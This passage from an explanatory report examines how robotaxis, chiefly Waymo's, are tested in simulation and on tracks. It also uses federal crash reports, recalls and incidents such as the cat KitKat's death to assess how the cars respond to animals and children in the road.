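A fleet's records could show which of Koopman's examples is closer to reality. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next surprise will be a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises. Both imaginary cars meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The car with 100 kinds has seen nearly all of them several times, so the estimate is close to zero. The car with 100,000 kinds has seen about 990 of them exactly once, so the estimate is 99 per cent. As with foreseeable scenarios,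 the result depends on how finely the developer sorts the surprises. If a dog beside a gas station counts as a different surprise from a dog beside a bakery, almost every surprise will look new.

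## What simulation and track tests have found

Engineers can put the same hazard in front of a car hundreds of times in a simulator or on a closed track and record what the car does. Most published tests of this kind measure whether the car avoids the first thing in its way, and provide much less information about what it might hit instead.

### Waymo's test of emergencies

Waymo tests new software in thousands of simulated emergencies before letting it drive without a human at the wheel. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which covers emergencies that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo checks for broken sensors and similar faults in other ways.

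The engineers first listed the conflicts that could happen where the cars would drive, by combining terms for road users, starting positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls. They then checked the list for gaps against police records, dashcam footage and recordings of ordinary drivers, and added conflicts from Waymo's own test driving. In San Francisco, for example, the test cars came across crowds of more than 20 pedestrians 50 times as often as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, so Waymo added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd or jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

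Waymo's staff acted out most of the scenarios on a closed track, using mannequins where a person would have been in danger, and recorded the car's sensor data. They could then change the other road users' positions or speeds in simulation to make a crash more likely. They generated the sensor data by computer for scenarios too dangerous or impractical to stage.

Waymo's test set for San Francisco and central Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios. The possible collision was with a pedestrian or cyclist in 48 per cent of them and with a vehicle in the rest, so none tested a conflict with an animal. Waymo may test conflicts with animals using its other methods. A car that brakes in time for a child behind a parked van would probably brake for a large dog too, but these results don't show how it would respond to a small one.

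To pass, the software had to do at least as well as a simulated human driver in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, in all conflicts with vehicles combined, and in all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists combined. Waymo compared the number of collisions and serious-injury events. A crash with another vehicle counted as a serious-injury event if it carried at least a 5 per cent risk of serious injury. The threshold was 10 per cent for cyclists and adult pedestrians. It was only 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians because children are more vulnerable and the injury model didn't account for age, not because a child's life was judged to be worth more.

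### The driver Waymo has to match

The simulated human is sober, awake and always looking at the hazard, though no real person drives like this all the time. Waymo calls this model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict".

The hardest part to model is the reaction time. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, a 2023 paper on road users' expectations, notes that real traffic often provides no clear moment at which to start the clock. Waymo's researchers start it when something first contradicts what the driver expected, and predict the reaction time from how quickly the danger becomes clear:

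reaction time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first surprising sign to the point where the need to act is obvious. For the dog, it might start when a nose appears between two cars and end when the dog is clearly running into the lane. The researchers fitted a and b to recordings of human crashes and near-crashes. To use invented values, if a were 0.4 seconds, b were 0.6 and the dog took half a second to emerge, the driver would react in 0.7 seconds. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo sets a lower value of a, which makes the simulated driver quicker and the test harder to pass.

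*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the source for what the simulated driver does next. The simulation runs braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best result. This favours the simulated driver, since a real one has to choose without knowing how each move will end. Deceleration takes about a quarter of a second to build up to 8.3 m/s². In a swerve, the car steers towards a point 4 metres to one side and, at 30 mph, about 15 metres ahead.

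On the street by the gas station, that point is over the kerb on the right and among the queuing cars on the left. Scanlon and colleagues rule out swerves that leave the road or hit fixed objects such as signs and raised kerbs, so the simulated driver would brake. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the driver would hit the dog at about 24 mph. Software that reacted in 0.3 seconds with the same brakes would hit it at about 12 mph, a much better result, but the test doesn't count collisions with dogs.

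The test doesn't measure the benefit of slowing down beside the queue, because the simulated driver starts at the speed and position the Waymo car had reached before the emergency. Scanlon and colleagues designed the test this way to separate the emergency response from the driving before it. The same limit applies to any comparison of this type, including the driver-model comparison Waymo cited after its car hit a child in Santa Monica.

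### Results and how far to trust them

Scanlon and colleagues tried the model on real fatal crashes. Of the 107 that happened in Chandler from 2008 to 2017, an engineering firm reconstructed 91. The researchers then ran simulations with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In 16 of the simulations, the software had to make an emergency manoeuvre because of somebody else's mistake.

| | Waymo's software | Simulated human |
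|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is small, but the risk of serious injury was also lower with the software than with the simulated human in all 16 cases. Waymo released the study in 2022, and the version that SAE International published in April 2026 (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) has the same figures, so the figures are weak evidence of how Waymo's newer software performs.

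In the larger test for San Francisco and Phoenix, the software met the standard for both collisions and serious injuries. Waymo claimed in a later post that its software consistently matches or beats the simulated human on both measures.

The software can pass without doing well in every scenario. The 35 groups average about 370 scenarios each. If ten in one group involved a gas station and the car failed all ten, it could still pass by doing better in the other 360. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) object to tests against human drivers because a good average can hide cases where the software failed and a human would have succeeded. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating the model in every variation isn't practical, and that keeping the groups small limits how much an average can hide.

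De Gelder and Op den Camp found that the share of collisions that count as preventable depends strongly on which model of a human driver the tester uses. Waymo chose its own model and set how strict it would be, so outsiders have reason to want the test repeated with another model. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology, describes a model that covers both when a driver reacts and which manoeuvre the driver chooses. A test that used such a model might no longer need to give the simulated driver the best of three attempts.

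To check its simulator against reality, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track before each launch, using the same software and soft mannequins. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Both conditions make the simulator more likely to overstate danger than understate it. Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score rarely changed by more than 1.5 per cent. These are good checks for pedestrians and cyclists, but tests with mannequins of people can't show whether the simulator models dogs accurately.

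Waymo's engineers also looked for gaps in the scenarios by reviewing 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which a human had taken over. The existing set did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. Nearly half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added the missing cases, but this check can find only the types of hazard that its test cars have already met.

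A count of collisions can be a poor guide to safety. In a group of simulated scenarios with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, a new version of Waymo's software collided more often than the old one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked harder and earlier. Waymo kept the new version because it still met the standard and seemed more cautious. Its engineers looked beyond the number of collisions to the likely harm, and in effect accepted a few more simulated contacts in exchange for fewer close passes at speed.

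### Tests on a track

Rating programmes such as Euro NCAP, which scores new cars for European buyers, test automatic braking with dummies. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues ran a Waymo car through some of the hardest tests from Euro NCAP and NHTSA. The car touched none of the dummies, which represented a child, an adult, a cyclist and another car.

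The testers had trouble creating an emergency. In one test, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. The Waymo car saw the dummy before the parked cars hid it, kept track of it and slowed down early, so the testers parked two more vehicles beside the first two and blocked the gaps underneath. They also removed a junction from the Waymo car's map and covered the track's signs, because the car kept slowing down for them.

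The early slowing is more encouraging for the dog scenario than the emergency braking. A car that can see under parked vehicles might detect a dog's legs before the dog runs out. But the child dummy started in plain view, and a dog that had been sitting in the queue might give no such warning. Schnelle and colleagues conclude that tests designed for driver assistance don't suit driverless cars. They all worked for Waymo, which would benefit if regulators agreed, but the modifications they describe support their conclusion.

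Two well-known Swedish tests involve large animals, but neither tests how software chooses what to do. In the moose test, which the magazine *Teknikens Värld* made famous, a driver swerves around an imaginary moose and back into the lane. A Mercedes A-Class rolled over during the test in 1997. The test shows whether a car stays under control in a swerve, but only cones line its path. The Swedish engineer Magnus Gens built a moose dummy from rubber plates so that carmakers could measure what a collision does to the car. Both tests address protecting people from an animal that weighs several hundred kilograms, not protecting a dog from a car.

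### Four open-source autopilots

Li and colleagues tested four downloadable driving programs that they hadn't developed: Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The results date from 2024 and don't show how a current robotaxi drives, but the method is useful because it looks for failures that the software could have avoided.

One testing method divides driving into following a road, merging and crossing a junction. For each, the testers calculate the positions and speeds at which the car can only just proceed safely. They use a case only if at least one safe response exists, so any crash is the software's fault. They also argue that a car that passes the hardest cases will pass the easier ones, so fewer tests are needed.

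All four autopilots had serious defects, including crashes, software failures and traffic violations. The crashes happened mainly because the software overestimated what the car could do when switching from approaching a junction cautiously to crossing it. Some of its assumptions about acceleration and braking were also unrealistic. In other cases, the software was so cautious that it held up traffic. Random testing would have missed many of the defects because they appeared only at particular combinations of distance and speed.

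The same kind of mistake could kill the dog. If the software assumes that the car can brake at 9 m/s² when the real figure is 8, it will calculate a stopping distance of 14 metres from 30 mph, but the car will need 15.3 metres. If the dog is 15 metres ahead, the software will calculate that the car can stop in time, and the car will hit the dog.

However, Li and colleagues would leave out this case if no safe response existed. Excluding such cases makes sense when the aim is to find the software's mistakes, but they are the ones that would show how the software ranks the dog, the woman and the pump.

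### Generating an elephant

A company can now generate test scenes with animals that its cars have hardly ever recorded. Waymo announced its World Model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates interactive 3D environments. Waymo (2026) shows simulated encounters with an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can produce things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images.

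Engineers can control the scene by describing it in words, by placing road users and changing the road layout, or by choosing a different path for the car. To test how the car handles a dog, they could start from a recording of a real street with a gas station, add a dog, and compare the results of braking and swerving. They could then repeat the test at night or in the rain. A recording alone doesn't allow this comparison, because it shows the street only from the path the car took.

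Such a test can show how the software responds to the generated dog, but the software may respond differently to a real one if the scene is inaccurate. A generated dog may run in a smooth line where a real one would hesitate and turn back. The simulated lidar data may look convincing to an engineer but include too many points on a small, dark animal, so the software detects it sooner than it would on the street.

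Waymo's announcement includes many examples but no measurements of these errors. The company's best answer is that it can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, which keeps the scenes close to real events. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo set a higher standard in 2022, writing that anyone who relies heavily on synthetic scenarios should also validate the simulated sensors and perception.

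A generated scene can also show the wrong outcome of an emergency. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a 2026 preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested two other models, Vista and GEM, which generate video of the next few seconds from a camera image and a planned path. Developers train such models mostly on recordings of driving that ended safely. The researchers gave Vista and GEM images taken half a second before the collision in 100 real accidents. Vista showed a collision in 9 per cent of the cases and GEM in 12 per cent. In the other videos, the car often slowed or stopped contrary to its planned path, or the gap ahead never closed, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

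The researchers then trained their own model on both ordinary driving and accident videos. It showed the collision in 86 per cent of the cases, but it also showed a collision that never happened in 8 per cent of safe clips from the same collection, compared with 2 per cent for each of the older models. People judged every video by eye.

They also tested the models on recordings from a van that a human drove towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. They used each model to help choose between braking and driving on at 30 moments when the dummy was entering the van's path. The new model led to braking every time, and Vista only 30 per cent of the time. Before the dummy moved, using Vista always led to the correct choice of driving on, while using the new model led to braking too early in three cases out of 30. Swerving wasn't an option, so the experiment shows whether a model can recognise danger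 ahead, but not whether it could compare hitting the dog with hitting the pump.

The choice came from a score with this form:

R = S × (w_T T + w_P P + w_C C)/(w_T + w_P + w_C)

T measures how much time the car keeps between itself and other road users, P is progress, C is comfort, and each w is a weight. S lowers the whole score if the video shows a collision, and lowers it more if the collision comes sooner. This is sensible because the car may still escape a later collision. But the car would reach the dog in about a second and the pump somewhat later, so hitting the pump would score higher if the score made no other distinction between the two crashes.

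The study didn't test Waymo's model, which learned from far more varied videos and may handle collisions better. Waymo could check this by giving its model the last half-second before real collisions, especially collisions with animals, and publishing how often the model generates the collision. Even when the Wisconsin researchers specified exactly how a pedestrian should move, the generated pedestrian moved sideways only about 84 per cent as far as intended. If the same were true of a dog meant to run 2 metres, it would stop about 30 centimetres short, which could turn a hit into a miss.

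### Marks out of ten

Real recordings, if there are enough of them, avoid the problem of invented dogs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 4,021 short recordings of rare situations from Waymo's cars. To estimate how rare these situations are, the researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving with automatic rules and a language model, which picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those miles, or roughly 0.03 per cent of all the miles searched. Animals share a category called "Foreign Object Debris" with furniture and broken glass.

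For each recording, trained raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision. Software proposes up to 64 paths and narrows them to about a dozen. The raters then choose three, at least one of which must be good. Every path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. A path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

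The rules imply a ranking of harms. The table shows the basic deductions for the gas station example, assuming that raters count hitting a dog as a safety problem.

| Path | Deductions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once but bumps the dog | Safety | 8 |
| Hits the dog without braking | Safety, reaction time | 6 |
| Mounts the kerb and narrowly misses the woman | Safety, legality | 6 |
| Mounts the kerb and hits the woman | Safety, legality | 6 |

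Braking rightly scores best, but a near miss and a serious injury get the same score under the basic rules. Raters may deduct more when a path breaks several rules at once, and any sensible rater would do so for the path that causes a serious injury. The rater therefore decides how much worse it is to hit the woman than the dog.

Researchers can then use the ratings to score other driving software. The software proposes a path, and the scoring formula checks where that path would put the car after 3 and 5 seconds. If the car would be close enough to one of the rated paths at both times, the proposed path gets the same score as that rated path. At 30 mph, "close enough" after 3 seconds means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road. If the car would be further away, the score falls quickly, but never below 4.

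That margin is large enough for a path that hits the dog to get full marks. Suppose the dog is 18 metres ahead and a car following the best path stops after 15.3 metres. A car following another path brakes a little later and stops after 19 metres, hitting the dog at about 9 mph. The two cars end up only 3.7 metres apart, so both paths get full marks. The formula is better for judging whether software chose the right general manoeuvre, such as stopping or turning, than whether it carried it out in time.

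Xu and colleagues address a different weakness. Older scores either penalise reasonable paths that differ from what the driver actually did or deduct heavily for leaving the road, even when that is the best way to avoid a crash. Their raters can approve a path that briefly leaves the road. A car that used a clear strip of pavement to avoid a child could therefore score well, but the rater would need to notice what else was on the forecourt.

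Poutine, the best of the published entries that Xu and colleagues describe, scored 7.99 out of 10. Its developers used the rating formula as a reward during training, so the software may have learned the formula's mistakes too.

### The second crash

None of these tests fully measures the harm that a swerve can cause after the car has avoided the first hazard. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that someone else may hit a Waymo car after it stops suddenly or enters another lane, but they leave this out because they would have to estimate how other people would behave. Their count of collisions also excludes impacts to the rear of the Waymo car, so it would omit a crash like the one in Los Angeles, where a car hit a Waymo that was braking for a dog. Scanlon and colleagues estimate injuries only for the first collision.

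The test also counts only contact with another road user as a collision. Suppose a child runs out instead of the dog, and the software avoids the child by driving over the kerb and knocking down a pump with nobody nearby. The software would have no collision recorded, while the simulated human, who isn't allowed to leave the road, would have hit the child. Most people would agree that the software did better. But it would get the same score if it had also missed the pump, so developers couldn't use this score to teach it to avoid the pump.

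Human raters come closest to judging the whole manoeuvre, because they can see the other road users and deduct points for a near miss. But those road users only repeat their recorded movements, so they don't brake or swerve in response to the car, even when real drivers would have.

Some second crashes are reasonable to leave out of a simulation because they depend on what other people do, which is hard to predict. The gas pump doesn't move, so a simulator that has the car's path can already calculate whether the car hits the pump and at what speed. Only the chance of a fire would need a separate estimate.

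## Animals and driverless fleets on public roads

Driverless cars have hit dogs, cats, raccoons and deer on public roads, and their operators must report many of these collisions to NHTSA. The reports are the closest thing to a real-world test of how the cars handle a dog in the road, but they cover only collisions, and the operators write the descriptions.

### Counting the collisions

Searches found no published count of animal collisions by company. Before a Waymo killed the shop cat KitKat in October 2025, NHTSA had logged 14 collisions between Waymos and animals, and at least five of the animals had died. KitKat's death and five later collisions brought the total to at least 20 by June 2026. Tesla has reported at least one animal strike by a robotaxi, and an Avride car ran over the duck in Austin. Waymo drives many more miles than either company, so these numbers can't show whose cars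 are better at avoiding animals.

Studies of the federal data don't count animal collisions separately either. Wiacek reported 21 impacts with pedestrians and animals combined, 15 of which involved cars with no safety driver. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort every operator's reports up to August 2026 and grouped animals with pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders.

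Counting the raw reports by hand can give a total that is too high or too low. Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that supplies its test drivers, sometimes file separate reports on the same crash, and Platform Aeronaut lists one animal strike that Transdev marked as a duplicate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents by removing such repeats. A search by category also misses some animals. Waymo had to correct its report on a dog in San Francisco because the first version didn't list the other party as an animal, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8632*.

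The reporting threshold has also changed. At first, operators had to report any physical contact. Since 16 June 2025, as Teoh and colleagues explain, they have had to report a crash that causes only property damage only if the damage exceeds a minimum cost similar to the one for police reports, typically $1,000. They must still report a crash if, for example, an airbag inflates or a vehicle needs towing. Because of this change, a fall in reported animal strikes after that date wouldn't prove that the cars had improved. Waymo (2025) had to adjust its safety statistics to the new rules.

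Harming an animal doesn't by itself require a company to report a crash. The order exists to find defects that endanger people, and NHTSA (2021) supports it with a court ruling about preventing serious injuries. Waymo's reports since the change suggest that pets may still qualify as property. Three reports on domestic animals in Austin and Los Angeles cite the order's category for less serious crashes and mention no damage to the car. The two on wild animals, a raccoon and a deer, cite a towed vehicle instead. Pets legally have owners, unlike wild animals, which would explain the difference. If Waymo does read the order this way, the data leave out crashes that kill a raccoon without disabling the car.

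Collisions with small animals are easy to miss even when the reporting rules cover them. Hitting a 4 kg cat at 30 mph changes the speed of an 1,800 kg car by less than 0.1 mph, and the cat may run off and die elsewhere. With no damage or complaint, the company may not know that anything happened. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified and that a company's access to crash data may affect what it reports.

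### What the cars did before impact

Fifteen narratives on Platform Aeronaut's tracker, all about Waymos, describe how an encounter with an animal led to a crash. They are a sample found through searches, not a full count.

| Response described in the narrative | Reports |
|---|---|
| Software slowed or braked, with no steering mentioned | 4 |
| Software slowed and moved left | 1 |
| Test driver took over shortly before impact | 1 |
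| No evasive manoeuvre mentioned | 9 |

Every software response described in the narratives includes slowing down. No car left the road or hit a fixed object. The software may also have responded in the nine reports in the last row, because narratives often omit facts. Jang found 512 crashes in which the coded part of the report named a police agency, and in at least 237 of them the narrative didn't mention police. Waymo could also have left out braking that started too late to matter.

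The car had very little chance of avoiding some of these animals, which came out from between parked cars or from behind a queue. Two hit the rear side of the car. One of the two, apparently a cat according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8120*, ran out in front of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph in Phoenix. Most of the car had passed by the time the animal reached it, so braking earlier might have put the animal under the front wheels.

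The two cases that are hardest to excuse involve dogs that weren't moving. In December 2024, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a dog lying motionless in its lane at 30 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9569* doesn't explain why, and mentions nothing that blocked the view. At that speed the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and it didn't have to predict where the dog would run. Two months earlier, another Waymo hit a small dog in San Francisco at 31 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9177*. A vehicle ahead had apparently already struck that dog, and could have hidden it until the last moment.

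It was 9:50 on a December evening, and the software may have classified the dog as a bag or a piece of clothing. Or, as with the duck in Austin, it may have classified the dog as an animal too small to brake for. The public report doesn't show which happened.

At least nine of the 15 crashes (60 per cent) happened in the dark, compared with the 41 per cent that Teoh and colleagues found among Waymo's more serious driverless crashes, though 15 is a small sample. The most likely reason is that cats, raccoons and deer are active at night. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should hamper a Waymo less than it hampers a human driver.

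Braking for an animal could also cause a rear-end crash. Among these narratives, only the May 2025 Los Angeles case fits. Platform Aeronaut lists the Waymo's speed as 0 mph, so it had apparently stopped before the other car hit it. Wiacek's percentages imply that about 50 of 1,437 light-vehicle crashes involved a self-driving car that was hit from behind while slowing down. Those cars slowed for various reasons, and the figure excludes cars that had already stopped after braking.

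Teoh and colleagues found that, overall, other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40 per cent less often per mile than human drivers. This doesn't suggest that Waymos are often hit because they brake abruptly. With only 13 such crashes, however, the true difference could be from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often. If the lower rate holds when a Waymo brakes for a dog, then r, the chance that braking injures someone, may be small in ordinary traffic.

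### Comparison with human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and other Waymo researchers. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. Waymo's crash rate was furthest below the human rate for crashes between vehicles at intersections, and its rate of single-vehicle crashes with injuries was also significantly lower.

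Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, not Waymo, reached a similar conclusion with another method. Their preprint, not yet accepted by a journal as of July 2026, found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind reported to police.

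None of this shows that Waymos are better than people at avoiding animals. Neither Waymo nor Teoh and colleagues put animal crashes in a separate category. Waymo mainly counts crashes that injure people or set off airbags, and a crash that kills a dog usually does neither. Teoh and colleagues kept only the 22 per cent of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Few people call the police after hitting a cat, so this step probably removed most of the animal crashes.

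Waymo's record with animals can't be compared fairly with that of human drivers, because nobody collects the number of pets that human drivers hit on the same streets. A rough comparison can be made with State Farm's estimate of 1.8 million animal collisions a year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is one collision per 1.8 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about 150 collisions, compared with the 20 or so that are known. This apparent reduction of almost 90 per cent is misleading, because many of State Farm's animals are deer on fast rural roads, where Waymo has driven very little. The estimate also leaves out human drivers who run over a cat without damaging the car, because they make no insurance claim.

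The crash rates are more useful for judging how often a driverless car leaves the road and hits something solid. Waymo counts two single-vehicle crashes with injuries in its 271.3 million miles, where it would expect 72 from human drivers. Jang compared the mix of crash types across all operators, a method that needs no mileage figures. Single-vehicle crashes again made up a smaller share for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. These numbers should be higher if driverless cars often swerved into poles, walls and pumps.

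The same comparison isn't possible for Tesla, Zoox or the other operators. Companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

### The San Francisco dogs and KitKat

The first animal death to attract wide attention happened in San Francisco on 21 May 2023, when a Waymo with a test driver behind the wheel killed a small dog. Guzman places the collision near a homeless encampment. Waymo said the system had identified the dog but didn't publish how long before contact, so its statement doesn't establish whether the software was at fault. If the software identified the dog three-tenths of a second before contact, it had too little time to respond usefully. If it had two seconds, either its prediction of the dog's path was wrong or the planner responded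 too weakly.

The Waymo that killed a cat named KitKat was pulling away from a kerb, so braking distance was not a factor. The car had stopped in the Mission District late on 27 October 2025 to pick up passengers. According to the company's report to NHTSA, a cat sat down partly under the front right corner, and a pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for it. The cat then moved further under the car. When the pedestrian stepped back, the car drove off and its right rear tyre ran over the cat. Witnesses said KitKat had been sitting in front of the car for seven seconds. Surveillance footage became public in December, so this is one of the few animal cases in which outsiders have evidence other than the company's account.

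The car could have avoided the collision by waiting. That would have delayed the passengers by a few seconds and put nobody in danger, so even someone who gives a cat's life very little weight should have wanted the car to wait. It is unclear what information the software had. Roof and side sensors can fail to detect a small animal once it goes under the car, and a planner that uses only current detections will treat that space as empty. A careful driver would remember that a cat had gone under the car and hadn't come out. The pedestrian reaching down was another clue, and would have been just as useful if a toddler had crawled there.

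The political argument that followed was mostly about who should control robotaxis. San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder backed a resolution to let counties decide, while critics replied that Waymos are less dangerous to animals than human drivers. Elon Musk predicted that self-driving cars would save many pets. They may well do so, since computers aren't distracted by phones, but the crash data aren't sufficient to confirm it.

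Some weeks later, on a Sunday evening, a Waymo carrying a family struck a dog in the same city. Waymo confirmed the collision. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes the dog as small and off its leash, and KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* reported that the dog was so severely injured that it had to be put down.

Futurism compared one passenger's online accounts of the crash. In one post, the passenger thought an average driver would have slammed on the brakes. In another, they weren't sure a person would have avoided the dog either. They also told the moderators of a Waymo forum that they hadn't seen the dog before the impact, which makes them a poor judge of how much time the car had. Their stronger point is that a human driver would have reacted differently to a bump followed by "a car full of screaming people".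 A driver who hits a dog can get out and help it, but a car that registers only a slight jolt may not detect that anything needs attention.

### Animal collisions in 2026

Four Waymo reports from the first half of 2026 involve animals, two of them at much higher speeds than the San Francisco cases. In January, a Waymo with a test driver was travelling at 49 mph in Del Valle, Texas, when a raccoon ran into its lane. Platform Aeronaut records that the car slowed but hit the raccoon with its front left side. In May, another Waymo hit a deer at 48 mph in Burlingame, California. The narrative on Platform Aeronaut does not mention braking or steering.

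Both reports record that a vehicle was towed, but a tow is weak evidence of serious damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, probably because operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself. The passenger in the deer case wasn't wearing a seat belt, which the planner would need to account for because a violent manoeuvre could have hurt them even if it had saved the deer.

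Also in May, a domestic animal in Los Angeles ran from the kerb into the path of a Waymo travelling at 28 mph. The car slowed, but its front right side hit and injured the animal, according to Platform Aeronaut.

The San Francisco case from June is the most interesting because the car steered. A Waymo was driving north at 16 mph when a dog came out between two parked cars to the Waymo's right. In the account that Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15403* reproduces, the car "began to slow and maneuver to the left". The dog kept running in the same direction, and they collided. Moving left would have helped if the dog had stopped or turned back.

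In hindsight, steering right might have taken the car behind the dog, but the parked cars were on that side, and perhaps an owner chasing the dog was too, so the report doesn't prove that the planner chose badly. It does show that Waymo's software doesn't only brake for dogs and may also steer into the free part of the road to gain some distance.

### The child in Santa Monica

In the best-documented emergency of this kind, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, after braking in its lane from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Those speeds come from Waymo, which also claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

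The claim is physically plausible. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 1.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. At 17 mph it covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, so Waymo is claiming that its software started to brake that much sooner than an attentive person would have. The difference in speed matters a great deal to the child, because a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

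However, the comparison comes from Waymo's own driver model, which starts at the speed the Waymo was already travelling. Under the same assumptions, a car approaching at 15 mph with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would have stopped about 60 centimetres short of the child. Whether a careful driver would have been going 2 mph slower outside a school matters at least as much as who brakes faster.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order a recall, opened an investigation alongside NHTSA's. When Teoh and colleagues discussed the case in July 2026, they cited the opening of the board's investigation but no findings from it.

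### Teslas and animals

One of Tesla's robotaxis hit an animal at 27 mph in September 2025, according to Carscoops. It was one of nine crashes the company reported for its Austin fleet between July and November of that year, when the cars carried a human who could intervene. Tesla redacted the narrative in its crash report, according to Electrek, so nobody outside the company and the regulator knows what kind of animal it was, whether the car braked, or whether the human did anything.

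Even less information is public about privately owned Teslas. The reporting rules for driver assistance are narrower than those for driverless cars, so there is usually no federal record when an owner's car runs over a cat and keeps going. Most of the evidence comes from video. Reuters reported in May 2026 on clips of Teslas hitting cats, dogs and deer.

Such clips can show that a failure happened but not how common it is, since owners rarely post a video of their car stopping normally for a cat. If a supervised car hits a deer, both the software and the human have failed to prevent it, because the human can brake in time to keep the software's mistake from becoming a crash. A collection of collisions could therefore make the software look worse than it is, because it leaves out uneventful drives, or better than it is, because it leaves out mistakes that human drivers corrected.

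A January 2026 video shows a Tesla veering off a highway, but viewers can't tell whether the software or the driver turned the wheel. The same doubt exists about the fatal crash on the California freeway. If the software steered away from something that wasn't there, the video would be a good argument for the strict conditions that Tesla has since placed on its automatic swerve. But the video isn't evidence of how the software ranks harms if the driver grabbed the wheel.

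### Near misses and private logs

The reports fit the idea that driverless cars mostly brake in their lane for animals, but they can't prove it, because successful manoeuvres aren't reported. If a fleet steered around 1,000 dogs and braked too late for five others, the public record would contain only the five cases of braking.

Unlike a successful swerve, a failed one that ends with the car hitting a wall or a gas pump is something an operator should have to report. The absence of reports of failed swerves is therefore better evidence than the absence of reports of successful ones. If Waymo has really had no crash of this kind in 271.3 million miles, the 3/λ rule puts the rate below about one per 90 million miles with 95 per cent confidence.

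That evidence is somewhat reassuring about swerving for animals in general, but we can infer little from it about gas stations. If a car meets a dog beside a gas station once every 100 million miles, as assumed earlier, Waymo's fleet would have had about three such encounters. A car that always steered onto the forecourt could easily get through three encounters without hitting a pump or a person.

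Records of near misses would fill much of the gap, but the public hears about near misses only by chance. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, describes a Waymo that narrowly avoided a toddler in a crosswalk. Nobody was hurt. Federal crash data would normally leave out such an event, or a near miss with a dog, if there was no contact or damage.

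Waymo could settle most of these questions by publishing data from its logs. For each animal that came within, say, 20 metres of a moving car, it could report when the software first detected the animal, how the software classified it, how hard the car braked and how far the car moved sideways. This data would show how often the cars steer in such encounters without revealing the planner's code. To learn what the software would let the car hit, outsiders would also need the paths it rejected and their scores, which companies have much stronger commercial reasons to keep secret.

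## What recalls and investigations show about ranking errors

Operators keep their planners' scores private, but American regulations require a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to describe it to NHTSA in a Part 573 report. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means sending new software to cars it already owns. In a few of these reports, Waymo has described how its software misjudged one hazard relative to another.

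### The utility pole with a low damage score

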